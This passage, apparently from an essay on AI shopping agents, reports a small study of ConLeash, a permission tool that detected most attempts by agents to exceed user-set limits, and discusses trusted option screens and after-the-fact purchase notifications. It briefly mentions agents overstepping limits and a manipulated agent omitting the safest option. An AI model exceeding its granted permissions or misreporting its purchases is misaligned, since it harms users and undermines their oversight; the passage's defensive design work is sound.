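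In a study of ConLeash with 16 participants, people gave lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could restrict them as when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. On records of 50 real agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of 291 attempts to go beyond the limits.

The study was small and covered general agent tools, not payments. It measured what people chose and preferred, not whether their limits would stop a bad purchase. Still, it suggests that people will use narrower permissions if the screen makes them easy to select. For the running shoes, the trusted surface could offer "only the $120 pair", "either pair, but ask above $130" and "either pair up to $200". Ordinary code, not the agent, would have to produce these options from verified product data, because a manipulated agent could leave out the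 safest one.

If an agent stops to ask a question while the user is asleep, the user can miss the purchase. AP2 also recommends notifying users about what their agents do, even during unattended purchases. A message such as "Bought the $199 racing shoe because the $120 training shoe was listed as sold out" wouldn't prevent the payment, but the user could check the claim in the morning and perhaps cancel the order before it ships.
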